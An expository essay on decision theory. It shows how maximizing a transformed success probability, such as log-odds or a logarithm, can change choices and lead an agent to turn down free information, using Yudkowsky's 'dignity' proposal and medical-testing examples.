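# Objectives that transform the chance of success, and why they can penalize information

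## What it means to maximize a function of the success chance

Some goals are either met or not, such as a patient's recovery or a proof's validity. An agent with such a goal can rank its options by their *success chance* p, the probability, given its present information, that the goal will be met. It can also choose the option with the highest g(p), where g is an increasing function such as the logarithm or the square. Such a rule is a *transformed objective*. Statisticians and machine-learning engineers use several of these, often for convenience, and people who work on problems with very poor odds sometimes adopt one to keep up their morale. Decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty, has tests for objectives of any kind, including these.

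A much-discussed example is a post on the forum LessWrong from 1 April 2022 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky put humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI close to zero. Doubling such a small chance still leaves it at roughly 0%, and few people can work hard for that. He suggested that they aim instead to die with "dignity", which he measured in humanity's log-odds of survival. On this scale, a project that doubles any tiny chance of survival earns one bit.

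A short summary on the same forum, *MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds*, treats the proposal as a change of goals, from survival to the log-odds of survival. Survival can take only two values, whereas its log-odds can be any real number, so there is always some progress to make. The summary cautions that the best policy for the new goal may differ from the best policy for the old one. Jeffrey Ladish's reply, *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, also reads Yudkowsky as telling people to maximize the log-odds of survival, and objects to the gloomy mindset rather than the arithmetic.

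Yudkowsky apparently meant the unit of dignity seriously, although he published the post on April Fool's Day and closed it by playing with the idea that the whole post was a prank. A colleague at MIRI later explained, with his approval, that only the title and that closing passage were jokes. One commenter called the objective incoherent because its ranking of a lottery over survival chances depends on the order in which the lottery resolves. Assessing that objection requires some formal tools, most of which predate the post by at least half a century.

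### Log-odds and other functions of a probability

The *odds* of success are p/(1 − p), the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Dividing the log-odds by ln 2, about 0.69, converts them into bits.

| Success chance p | Odds | Log-odds | Log-odds in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.91 | −9.96 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 | −6.63 |
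| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 | −3.17 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 | 3.17 |

Equal steps on this scale correspond to very unequal steps in probability. Going from 0.1% to 1% adds less than one percentage point but gains 2.31 units, slightly more than the 2.20 gained by going from 50% to 90%. Doubling a chance of 0.1% adds almost exactly one bit, which is where Yudkowsky's unit comes from. Doubling adds about one bit only when the chance is small. Going from 40% to 80% adds 2.58 bits, because it also divides the chance of failure by three.

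Statisticians like the log-odds scale because evidence adds up on it. By Bayes's rule, the odds after an observation equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition. A lab result four times as probable in sick people as in healthy people adds two bits to the log-odds of sickness, whether the doctor's initial estimate was 1% or 50%.

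Probability plotted against log-odds gives the S-shaped logistic curve, which is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. A project that raises the log-odds by 0.1 therefore adds about 2.5 percentage points to a success chance of 50%, but only about 0.01 percentage points to a success chance of 0.1%.

Log-odds are one choice of g among many. These choices differ in their slope, which determines how much a small gain in probability raises g at a given p. If g is the success chance itself, the slope is constant, so a percentage point counts the same everywhere. The logarithm, ln p, rises from minus infinity at p = 0 to zero at p = 1 with slope 1/p, so a small gain at 1% counts about a hundred times as much as the same gain near certainty. For small chances, ln p and the log-odds are almost equal (−6.908 and −6.907 at 0.1%). They diverge near p = 1, where the slope of ln p falls to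 1 while the slope of the log-odds, 1/(p(1 − p)), grows without limit.

The arcsine of the square root of p, like the log-odds, is steep near both ends and gentler in the middle, but the effect is milder and its value stays finite. Its slope at 1% is about five times its slope at 50%, compared with about twenty-five times for the log-odds.

Squaring the chance of success, p, has the opposite effect to taking its logarithm. The curve p² gets steeper as p rises, so the same increase in p adds most to p² when success is already likely. Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* uses this function to illustrate a risk-averse agent in risk-weighted expected utility theory, which the philosopher Lara Buchak defends as an alternative to the standard account of rational choice. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, this agent values an option with success chance p at p².

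Another function, 1 − (1 − p)^k, is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds when each has success chance p. With k = 10, it turns a 1% chance into 9.6%, a 10% chance into 65% and a 50% chance into 99.9%, so raising p further adds almost nothing. A threshold function assigns 0 to every success chance below a cut-off and 1 to every chance at or above it. It is increasing only in the weak sense that it never decreases.

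People already maximize several of these functions in practice, sometimes without having chosen them as objectives. Davis and Recht (2025) showed in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that popular methods for training language models on right-or-wrong answers amount to maximizing the average, over the training questions, of p itself or of something close to ln p or the arcsine of √p. A small change to one of the methods makes the objective approximately the log-odds.

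### Concave, convex and Jensen's inequality

A function is *concave* if, between any two points on its graph, the graph never dips below the straight line joining them. It is *convex* if the graph never rises above that line. The logarithm and 1 − (1 − p)^k are concave, and the square is convex. The log-odds and the arcsine function are concave below p = 1/2 and convex above it. A function whose graph is a straight line is both concave and convex.

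The distinction matters whenever an agent averages over possible success chances. Suppose the success chance will turn out to be either 10% or 90%, with equal probability, so that it averages 50%. The logarithm of the average is −0.69. The average of the two logarithms is lower, −1.20, because falling from 50% to 10% lowers the logarithm more than rising from 50% to 90% raises it. The order reverses for the square, since the square of the average is 0.25 and the average of the squares is 0.41. The general rule is *Jensen's inequality*, which says that the average of a concave function's values is never more than the function's value at the average. For a convex function it is never less, and for a straight line the two are equal.

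When the chance of success is uncertain, the average log-odds are lower than the log-odds of the average chance if all the possible chances are below 50%, and higher if they are all above 50%. If the chance is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, the average log-odds are −3.40, lower than the −2.84 for the average chance of 5.5%. If it is equally likely to be 90% or 99%, the average log-odds are 3.40, higher than the 2.84 for the average chance of 94.5%.

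### Expected utility and lotteries within lotteries

The standard theory of choice under uncertainty assigns each outcome a number, its *utility*, and values an option by its *expected utility*, the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a doctor cares only whether a patient recovers, and gives recovery a utility of 1 and anything else a utility of 0. A drug that works with probability 0.6 then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, which is its success chance, p. If the doctor gave the two outcomes other utilities, expected utility would still be a straight-line function of p.

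In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility theory from conditions on an agent's preferences among lotteries with known probabilities, rather than simply assuming that agents prefer higher averages. In 1954 Leonard Savage derived the probabilities as well. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes his framework, which consists of states of the world, which the agent does not control; outcomes, which the agent cares about; and acts, which are functions that assign an outcome to every state. If the agent's preferences among acts meet Savage's conditions, there is exactly one probability function, and a utility function unique up to the choice of zero and unit, such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility.

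The main condition is *independence*. In Ye's formulation, for any options a, b and c and any event E, the agent prefers "a if E happens, otherwise c" to "b if E happens, otherwise c" exactly when it prefers a to b. Suppose the doctor must write a prescription today, and there is an even chance that the patient will move tonight to a specialist clinic whose own treatment works 90% of the time. Drug C works with probability 0.6 and drug A with probability 0.5. If the patient moves, the prescription makes no difference. If the patient stays, C is better, so by independence the doctor should prescribe C. The overall chance of recovery is also higher with C, at 75% compared with 70% for A. The possible move halves the gap between the drugs but doesn't change which one is better.

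The prescription is also a *two-stage lottery*, a gamble whose first stage decides which second gamble the patient faces. Multiplying out the probabilities gives a single lottery, here with a 75% chance of recovery. *Reduction* is the principle that the agent should treat the two-stage lottery and this single lottery as equal. An agent that maximizes expected utility does so automatically, because a correctly weighted average of averages is the overall average. An agent with a transformed objective can either multiply out the probabilities and apply g once, to 75%, or apply g to the 60% and the 90% separately and average the results. Both methods give the same answer when g is a straight line.

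### Why an expected-utility maximizer never loses by looking first

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. The chance that a horse wins, given only that the champion jockey is riding, may be correct relative to that one fact, but no bettor would rely on it alone if more facts were available. I. J. Good answered in a 1967 note, where he proved that if evidence is free, an agent that maximizes expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at it before choosing. The agent expects to do strictly better unless the same act would be best whatever the evidence turned out to be. Torsell finds earlier versions of this idea in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey from the 1920s, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Savage's book.

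To illustrate the proof, suppose a doctor thinks a patient's infection is equally likely to be strain 1 or strain 2. Drug A cures 90% of strain 1 infections and 10% of strain 2 infections. For drug B, these rates are reversed. Drug C cures 60% of infections of either strain. Without further information, A and B each offer a 50% chance of recovery, so the doctor prescribes C. Now suppose a free test identifies the strain correctly 70% of the time. Each cell in the table below shows the probability that the test gives a certain result *and* the patient then recovers on a certain drug.

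| Test result | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C | Best in the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strain 1 | 33% | 17% | 30% | 33% |
| Strain 2 | 17% | 33% | 30% | 33% |
| Total | 50% | 50% | 60% | 66% |

A doctor who prescribes without the test has to pick one column for both rows, and the best column total is 60%. A doctor who waits for the result can pick the best cell in each row, and these add up to 66%. Choosing row by row can never give a lower total, because the doctor can still pick the same column in every row.

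Good's proof is this observation in symbols. Let the hypotheses be H₁, H₂ and so on, let uᵢⱼ be the utility of act j when hypothesis i is true, and let E₁, E₂ and so on be the possible results of looking. Define

f(k, j) = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ,

which is the entry in row k and column j of the table. Acting without the evidence is worth maxⱼ Σₖ f(k, j), the best column total. After result k, an agent that has updated by Bayes's rule picks the act with the highest value of Σᵢ P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) uᵢⱼ. That quantity equals f(k, j) divided by P(Eₖ), so weighting it by the probability of the result restores f(k, j), and the plan of looking first is worth Σₖ maxⱼ f(k, j). Let j* be the best act without evidence. In every row f(k, j*) is at most maxⱼ f(k, j), and adding up the rows gives

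Σₖ maxⱼ f(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(k, j).

The difference between the two sides is the *value of information*, six percentage points in the example.

Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* traces a second proof, which uses Jensen's inequality, back to Ramsey's note. Let q be the doctor's probability that the infection is strain 1, and plot each drug's expected utility against q. Each drug gives a straight line. If the doctor always prescribes the best drug, the expected utility follows the upper edge of the three lines. It falls along B's line until q = 37.5%, stays flat along C's until q = 62.5%, and then rises along A's. The upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex. An agent that expects to learn correctly expects its future probability to equal its present one on average. By Jensen's inequality, the average height of the edge after learning is therefore at least its height now.

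The picture also shows that evidence is worth nothing if every possible result leaves q on the flat stretch, because the doctor would prescribe C regardless. A test that was right only 60% of the time would do this, moving q from 50% to either 60% or 40%. The 70% test moves q to either 70% or 30%, and the edge is at 66% at both points. A perfect test would move q to 0% or 100% and raise the chance of recovery to 90%.

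These tests can be ordered by how informative they are. The statistician David Blackwell studied this order in general form in 1951, using a definition from the mathematicians Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. One experiment is more informative than another if, whatever acts are available, an agent can attain with the first every profile of expected losses attainable with the second. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* lists equivalent conditions. One is that every agent that updates by Bayes's rule and maximizes expected utility does at least as well with the more informative experiment. Another is that someone who has the more informative experiment's results can imitate the other experiment by adding random noise. For example, reversing a randomly chosen quarter of the 70% test's reports produces the 60% test. A third is that the more informative experiment spreads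 the agent's later probabilities more widely around the same average. Good's theorem is the special case in which the less informative option is no experiment.

Information is "free", on Ye's definition, only if neither looking nor what the agent finds alters the utility of any outcome. Skyrms adds that looking must not disturb the facts the decision depends on, and gives the example of an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello lights their only match to check that it is dry. The agent must also be certain that it will update correctly and then choose the act that is best by its new probabilities. The proof also needs Savage's separation of acts from states. It fails in Richard Jeffrey's theory, where an act can be worth less merely because it is bad news about facts it does not influence.

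Ye discusses a further condition, that the agent can tell what its evidence is. An observer might see a one-handed clock with four positions so poorly that a glance rules out only the position opposite the true one. If the hand is at 1, the glance leaves 4, 1 and 2, so the observer becomes two-thirds confident that the number is even. If the hand is at an even position, the observer becomes two-thirds confident that the number is odd. If offered bets on odd and even that each pay 40 cents for a win and cost 60 cents for a loss, the observer would decline both before looking, but would take the wrong one every time after looking. The doctor with a legible laboratory report can tell what the evidence is, so under the assumptions of the proof, a doctor who refused the free test could not be maximizing the patient's expected chance of recovery.

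## Checking whether the transformation changes any choice

In the earlier example, drug C cures 60% of patients, and drugs A and B cure 50% each. A doctor choosing without a test will prescribe C whether they compare the chances themselves, their logarithms (−0.51 against −0.69), their squares (0.36 against 0.25) or their log-odds (0.41 against 0). A strictly increasing function g keeps numbers in the same order, so for one choice among options that end in either success or failure, maximizing g(p) is the same as maximizing the chance of success p.

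### A single choice with two outcomes

The equivalence extends to lotteries over such options, provided the agent accepts reduction and applies g only after multiplying out the probabilities. Suppose options a and b have success chances p_a and p_b. Mix each of them with a third option c, so that the agent gets a or b with probability λ and otherwise gets c. The overall success chances are

λp_a + (1 − λ)p_c and λp_b + (1 − λ)p_c.

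If options a and b are each mixed with c, with probability λ > 0 of getting the original option, the mixtures' chances of success differ by λ(p_a − p_b). This has the same sign as p_a − p_b, so mixing with c never reverses the preference, and the agent satisfies independence. It ranks every option as an expected-utility maximizer would with a utility of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The agent makes the same choices whether it maximizes p, ln p or p².

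Experimental economists rely on this result. Many theories of auctions and bargaining assume that people are neutral towards risk, but most people are cautious about money. *On the Performance of the Lottery Procedure for Controlling Risk Preferences* (Berg, Rietz and Dickhaut, 2008) describes how experimenters can address this by paying subjects in lottery tickets, each of which raises the chance of winning the better of two prizes. With only two outcomes, a subject's expected utility is a straight-line function of that chance, as the doctor's was. Subjects who maximize expected utility should therefore maximize the average number of tickets they win, however cautious they are about money.

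Rank-dependent utility looks like an exception, since these theories let an agent weight probabilities unequally. For a gamble with a worse outcome x₁ and a better outcome x₂, Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, gives the value

u(x₁) + r(p)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)],

where p is the probability of the better outcome and r is a function that never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. The agent starts from the worst it can get and adds the possible gain, weighted by r(p) instead of p. If r(p) = p² and the agent values money linearly, a coin flip between $0 and $100 is worth $25. If the outcomes are failure and success, with utilities 0 and 1, the formula shrinks to r(p). That is a transformed objective like any other, so when r is strictly increasing this agent also chooses whatever maximizes p. Where r is flat, the agent is indifferent between chances that a success-maximizer would distinguish. In Buchak's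 most cautious case r is zero for every p below 1, and the agent sees no difference between a 1% and a 99% chance.

Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, used the same reasoning to get people to report their beliefs honestly. Their subjects looked at a spinning cage of red and white balls and reported what percentage were red. The experimenters then drew a ball and awarded points, each worth a 1% chance of winning $50. A report of 30 earned 51 points if the ball was red and 91 if it was white. Someone who believes that 30% of the balls are red has a 79% chance of winning with that report (0.3 × 51% + 0.7 × 91%) and a lower chance with any other. A rank-dependent agent with the same belief and a strictly increasing r values that report at r(79%) and every other report at less, so it also reports 30.

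This conclusion depends on reduction. Suppose an agent with g(p) = p² squares the 51% and the 91% separately and then averages the squares. The honest report then scores 0.66, but reporting that there were no red balls scores 0.70, the highest score available, so the agent would report zero.

People often don't behave as the equivalence predicts. Oechssler and Sofianos (2019), in *The Binary Lottery Procedure does not induce risk neutrality*, offered 119 people a choice of four options that paid in tokens, each worth a 1% chance of winning €5. A coin flip between 72 and 16 tokens gave the best overall chance, 44%. Only 34% chose it, and 58% chose one of two safer options, either 38 tokens for certain or a flip between 52 and 28. In another task, with ten choices between lotteries, 17% of the subjects with consistent answers maximized their chance of winning, and only 11 out of 110 did so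 in both tasks. These proportions were similar to those in earlier experiments at the same laboratory that paid in money.

Harrison and his co-authors had more success. Cautious people paid in money tend to shade their reports towards 50%, and the subjects rewarded with chances of winning did this less. Even so, it would be risky to assume that an agent multiplies out its probabilities just because it should. Many of the Heidelberg subjects may have treated tokens like money. Someone who averaged the logarithms of the two chances would have picked the flip between 52 and 28 tokens, accepting a 40% chance of winning when a 44% chance was available.

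### Four openings

The proof assumed a single success chance, only two outcomes, no competing considerations and a function g that the agent applies last. In practice, g can start to change choices through four openings:

- The agent may average g over what it might learn. It works out g(p) for each possible result of a test and then takes the mean, which by Jensen's inequality usually differs from g of the average chance.
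- The agent may sum g over several problems, as in training a language model on many questions at once.
- The agent may weigh g against a cost, or the options may have a third possible outcome besides success and failure.
- The agent may have to keep p above a floor, which can rule out a gamble that would raise the success chance on average.

Information and floors take longer to explain, but the effects of adding up problems and of paying costs appear even in a single decision with nothing to learn.

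### Adding up several problems

A research team has a month to work on two equally important problems. If it concentrates on the easier one, it has a 90% chance of solving that problem and a 10% chance of solving the other. If it divides its time more evenly, the chances are 70% and 20%.

| | Concentrate | Divide |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of success | 90% and 10% | 70% and 20% |
| Average chance | 50% | 45% |
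| Average of ln p | −1.20 | −0.98 |
| Average log-odds | 0 | −0.27 |
| Average of p² | 0.41 | 0.27 |

If the team concentrates its time, it has a 90% chance of solving the easier problem and a 10% chance of solving the harder one, so it solves one problem on average. Dividing its time changes those chances to 70% and 20%, which lowers the average to 0.9. A team that maximizes the average of ln p will still divide its time. At chances of 90% and 10%, a small gain on the harder problem counts nine times as much as an equal gain on the easier one. Raising the harder problem's chance from 10% to 20% adds 0.69 to the sum of ln p, while lowering the easier problem's chance from 90% to 70% subtracts only 0.25.

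The log-odds and the square both favour concentrating here, but they can go wrong elsewhere. Suppose one plan gives chances of 99.9% and 50% on two problems, and another gives 90% on each. The even plan solves 1.8 problems on average, and the uneven plan solves only 1.5. But the log-odds add up to 6.9 for the uneven plan and 4.4 for the even one, because log-odds rise so much between 90% and 99.9%.

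If one plan gives every problem at least as high a chance of success as any other plan does, it has the highest sum of g for every strictly increasing g. The choice of g can therefore change which plan is best only when raising the chance on one problem means lowering it on another. Davis and Recht make this point about language models. If a model is flexible enough to answer every training question correctly with certainty, the choice of g doesn't change the best attainable result, though it may affect how training reaches it. They add that the practical effects are hard to guess when there are several questions, and they see no reason to prefer any transformation to p itself.

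### When a product of chances is the real goal

The sum of ln p over several problems is the logarithm of the product of their chances. If the research team needs both results, perhaps because they are two halves of one proof, and success on one is independent of success on the other, then this product is the team's chance of getting what it wants. It is 9% if the team concentrates and 14% if it divides its time. The log objective is then correct, because the two problems are parts of a single goal that the team either achieves or doesn't.

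The sum of the log-odds has no such natural use. For independent problems, it is the logarithm of a ratio that few people would want to maximize, the chance that all succeed divided by the chance that all fail. The plan with chances of 99.9% and 50% scores well because both attempts fail only 0.05% of the time, compared with 1% for the plan with two chances of 90%.

Another reason to multiply chances is fairness. Suppose ten colleagues eat together every week. Seven like only the Thai restaurant and three like only the pizzeria, and they agree to choose by lottery. Always eating Thai food pleases the most people on average. Tossing a fair coin makes the worst-off person's chance as high as possible. Choosing Thai food 70% of the time maximizes the sum of the logarithms of everyone's chances, which is 7 ln x + 3 ln(1 − x) when x is the chance of Thai food.

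*Fair mixing* (2017) analyses this rule, which economists call the Nash rule, for groups whose members either like an outcome or do not. It describes the rule as a familiar compromise between the utilitarian rule, which maximizes the sum of the chances, and the egalitarian rule, which favors the worst-off. The Nash rule fits the idea that each of n people owns an equal share of the decision. If s people all like some outcome, their average chance of getting something they like should be at least s/n. In the lunch example, the three pizza lovers get exactly their 30%. However, the lottery pleases 5.8 people a week on average, while always choosing the Thai restaurant would please seven.

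Telecommunications engineers arrived at the same rule, called *proportional fairness*, when dividing network capacity among users. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) defines an allocation as proportionally fair if, for every possible move away from it, the users' percentage gains and losses add up to zero or less. Such an allocation also maximizes the sum of the logarithms. Moving the research team from chances of 90% and 10% to chances of 70% and 20% would lower the easier problem's chance by 22% and raise the harder problem's by 100%. The changes add up to a gain of 78%, so concentrating is not proportionally fair.

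The logarithm also has a fairness property that distinguishes it from other functions one might sum. In *On the Fairness of Additive Welfarist Rules*, Celine, Suksompong and Yuen study ways of dividing goods that cannot be split, such as a car and a piano, by maximizing the sum of some function of each person's utility. Earlier work had shown that only the logarithm guarantees that nobody will envy another person's bundle once some single item is removed from it, and their paper strengthens that result. Someone who wants this kind of fairness therefore has a reason to choose ln p over, say, the arcsine function.

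A log objective can favour fairness over total success because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. It ranks chances of 99% and 0% below two chances of 1%, even though the average number of successes is 0.99 for the first pair and only 0.02 for the second. When the chances belong to different people, the purpose of the objective may be to avoid leaving anyone with no chance. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) uses a product in this way for a system that makes repeated choices on behalf of several parties. It multiplies the parties' shares of the decision, so any policy that gives one party no share scores zero.

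It is harder to see what would be unfair about neglecting an exam question or a lemma, since neither has a claim to an equal share of someone's time. If only the total mark counts, a student who maximizes a sum of logarithms is pursuing a different goal and should expect a lower mark whenever the two goals conflict. Research projects fall somewhere in between, since patients or staff may depend on a neglected project.

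### Costs and third outcomes

A cost can make g matter even when there is only one problem. Suppose an agent maximizes ln p minus its costs, counting each $1 million as one unit. Doubling any success chance adds ln 2, or 0.69, so the agent will pay up to about $693,000 to go from 0.1% to 0.2%, and the same to go from 40% to 80%. Yet over a thousand attempts, the first improvement would bring one extra success on average, and the second would bring four hundred. An agent that valued success at a fixed sum would pay up to four hundred times as much for the second improvement as for the first, while one that used log-odds would pay about 2.6 times as much.

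The logarithmic prices make sense for one kind of agent. If each option has a known cost c, in millions of dollars, ranking options by ln p − c is the same as ranking them by p × e^(−c). This is the expected utility of someone for whom success at cost c is worth e^(−c) and failure is worth zero, however much money is left. A patient with a dangerous illness and no heirs might have these preferences, since they would have no use for the money if they died. A hospital would not, because it can spend whatever it saves on the next patient.

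A fixed budget avoids this problem. If the hospital has $500,000 for one patient's treatment and cannot use the remainder for anything else, it should buy the affordable treatment with the highest p, and any strictly increasing g will select the same one. The function g can change the choice when the hospital has to decide how much an improvement is worth.

Costs have this effect because they create more outcomes. Success for $1,000 and success for $1 million are different results, and a single success chance no longer describes an option completely. Rank-dependent utility deals with additional outcomes by climbing from the worst to the best. Take a gamble that pays $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4 and $4 with probability 1/4. In Buchak's version its value is

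u($1) + r(1/2)[u($2) − u($1)] + r(1/4)[u($4) − u($2)],

where each step up carries a weight that depends on the chance of getting at least that far. If the agent values money linearly and r(p) = p², the gamble is worth about $1.38, compared with an average payout of $2.

Some early theories transformed the probability of each outcome separately. *Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance* (Wakker, 1989) explains why this fails. Suppose a coin flip pays either $101 or $100. Squaring each probability separately gives it a value of 0.25 × 101 + 0.25 × 100, or $50.25. If we reduce the better prize to $100, the gamble pays $100 for certain, with a weight of 1, so its value rises to $100 even though one of its prizes has become worse. The rank-dependent formula avoids this problem, since it gives $100.25 before the reduction and $100 after it.

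The transformation still violates independence once there are three outcomes, as an example from the economist Maurice Allais shows. Many people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The same people often prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No expected-utility maximizer can have both preferences, because the two choices differ only in the other 89% of cases, where both options pay nothing in the first choice and $1 million in the second.

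A rank-dependent agent can have both preferences. Let r(p) = p², and let the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 2. The 10% chance of $5 million is then worth 0.020, and the 11% chance of $1 million is worth 0.012. The certain million is worth 1, slightly more than the gamble's 0.990. Buchak regards such preferences as rational, because people may reasonably care about the worst that could happen as well as the average. A defender of expected utility would call them a mistake. If $0 and $5 million were the only possible prizes, however, the two theories would recommend the same choices.

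### Questions to ask of a stated objective

A reader who meets an objective with a logarithm, a square or a log-odds term in it can look for the openings with these questions:

1. Does the agent average over what it does not yet know before applying g, or afterwards? "The log-odds of the expected success chance" is harmless in a single choice, but "the expected log-odds of success" may not be.
2. Does the objective contain more than one success chance? If it does, find out whether the agent must trade one against another, and whether the true aim is the total number of successes, success on everything at once or a fair division.
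3. Does the agent add anything to g(p) or subtract anything from it, such as money or effort? Can an attempt end in partial success, or in some disaster worse than failure?
4. Must p reach a certain level, or is g flat over some range?

A small change in how someone uses Yudkowsky's "dignity", humanity's log-odds of survival, can make the transformation affect their choices. If they calculate each plan's overall chance of survival and then rank the plans by log-odds, they will choose the plan with the best chance. The transformation can change their choice if they ask how many evenings of work one bit of dignity is worth, because they are then weighing a cost against g(p). It can also do so if they compare research programmes by the dignity they expect to have after seeing the results, because they are then averaging g over what they might learn.

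## Calculating what the objective charges for information

An agent that averages g over what it might learn can put a negative value on evidence that costs nothing. The value takes four steps to work out:

1. List the possible results of looking, with their probabilities.
2. For each result, find the agent's success chance after it has updated its beliefs and taken the best action open to it.
3. Apply g to each of those chances and take the average, weighted by the probabilities of the results.
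4. Subtract g of the best success chance available without looking.

If result s has probability M(s) and leaves the agent with a success chance of p_s, and the best chance without looking is p₀, the value of the evidence is

Σ_s M(s) g(p_s) − g(p₀).

When g is the success chance itself, this is the ordinary value of information, which is never negative by Good's theorem. The second step gives the same chances for every strictly increasing g, so any difference between two such agents comes from the averaging.

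### Evidence that changes no action

Suppose a patient has already had the only treatment for an illness, which works 10% of the time. A blood test predicts the outcome correctly 80% of the time, both for patients who will recover and for those who will not. The result is favourable with probability 26% (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), which raises the chance of recovery to 0.08/0.26, or 30.8%. An unfavourable result lowers it to 2.7%. No decisions remain, so the average chance of recovery is still 10%. Someone who cares only about recovery therefore has no reason to order the test or avoid it, whereas the transformed objectives give a reason to do one or the other.

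| Objective | Value of the test | Equivalent to changing the 10% chance to |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | 10% |
| ln p | −0.676 | 5.1% |
| Log-odds | −0.665 | 5.4% |
| Arcsine of √p | −0.047 | 7.4% |
| p² | +0.015 | 15.9% |

The functions have different scales, so the right-hand column gives the better comparison. An agent that maximizes ln p would rather have its success chance cut from 10% to 6% than see the result.

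The signs follow from Jensen's inequality. A test that changes no action spreads p around the same average, and this spread lowers the expected value of g(p) when g is concave and raises it when g is convex.

| Objective | Shape | Attitude to evidence that changes no action |
|---|---|---|
| p | Straight | Indifferent |
| ln p, and 1 − (1 − p)^k for k above 1 | Concave | Refuses it |
| Log-odds, arcsine of √p | Concave below 1/2, convex above | Refuses it if every result leaves p below 1/2, seeks it if every result leaves p above 1/2, and otherwise depends on the test |
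| p² | Convex | Seeks it |
| Threshold | One step up | Never gains from it at or above the cut-off, never loses from it below |

An agent that maximizes log-odds will therefore tend to avoid news when it is pessimistic and look for news when it is optimistic.

Only the curvature of g matters here. *Can anticipatory feelings explain anomalous choices of information sources?* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2006) studies people who choose information sources by averaging some function of their later beliefs. Adding a multiple of p to that function changes none of these choices, because the average of p after any test equals p before it. For example, p² − 2p falls as p rises, so an agent that maximized it would try to fail. But that agent would pick the same tests as one that maximized p², as long as no action depended on the results.

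### The exact charge in terms of relative entropy

The size of the charge depends on *relative entropy*, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the possible results of a test, it is

KL(P, Q) = Σ_s P(s) ln(P(s)/Q(s)).

*The Cost of Information* (Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz, 2018) explains the KL divergence as an expected log-likelihood ratio. If P is the true distribution, KL(P, Q) is the average amount by which a result shifts the log-odds in favour of P over Q. It is zero when P and Q are the same and positive otherwise. Swapping P and Q usually changes its value.

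Let P₁ be the distribution of results if the goal will be met and P₀ the distribution if it will not. By Bayes's rule, result s adds ln(P₁(s)/P₀(s)) to the log-odds of success. If the goal will be met, which has probability p, the average addition is KL(P₁, P₀). If it will not, the log-odds fall by KL(P₀, P₁) on average. The expected change in the log-odds is therefore

p·KL(P₁, P₀) − (1 − p)·KL(P₀, P₁).

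The blood test makes errors equally often in both directions, so both relative entropies equal 0.8 ln 4 + 0.2 ln(1/4), or 0.83. At p = 10%, the expected change is 0.1 × 0.83 − 0.9 × 0.83, or −0.67. In Yudkowsky's units, that is a loss of almost one bit of dignity, about the same as the loss from halving a small chance of survival. For any test with balanced errors, the formula simplifies to (2p − 1) times a single relative entropy. An agent that maximizes log-odds will therefore refuse such a test whenever p is below 50%, but at 90% it will value the blood test at +0.67.

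For ln p, let M be the overall distribution of results, which mixes P₁ and P₀ in the proportions p and 1 − p. Bayes's rule turns the success chance p into p × P₁(s)/M(s), so ln p changes by ln(P₁(s)/M(s)). Averaging over M gives

−KL(M, P₁).

The blood test has a 26% chance of a favourable result overall and an 80% chance if the patient will recover. The charge is 0.26 ln(0.26/0.80) + 0.74 ln(0.74/0.20), or about 0.68. It is large when the probabilities the agent gives to the results are very different from those it would give if success were certain.

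The log-odds exceed ln p by −ln(1 − p), which is an increasing, convex function of p. An agent that maximizes log-odds therefore values any free evidence at least as highly as one that maximizes ln p, whether or not the evidence affects its actions. Whitmeyer (2022), in *Making Information More Valuable*, proves the corresponding result for expected-utility maximizers. One agent values every piece of information at least as much as a second agent if and only if the first agent's best attainable payoff, as a function of its beliefs, equals the second's plus a convex function.

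Relative entropies add up over independent tests, and Pomatto and his co-authors use this fact to build a theory of the cost of producing information. They require that two independent experiments together cost the sum of their separate costs, so phoning 100 customers costs ten times as much as phoning 10. They also require that an experiment with a 50% chance of producing data costs half as much as the same experiment when it is certain to produce data. They add a continuity condition and the requirement that equally informative experiments cost the same. Every cost function that meets these four conditions is a weighted sum of relative entropies, with one weight for each ordered pair of hypotheses.

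The log-odds formula has the same terms, but one of them has a plus sign. A second blood test, with errors independent of the first, would lower the patient's log-odds by another 0.67 on average, and ten tests would lower them by 6.7. A pessimist who maximizes log-odds thus treats free tests much as a firm treats tests it must pay for. Under ln p, the penalty per test rises slightly, since the penalty for two tests is 1.37, slightly more than twice the penalty for one.

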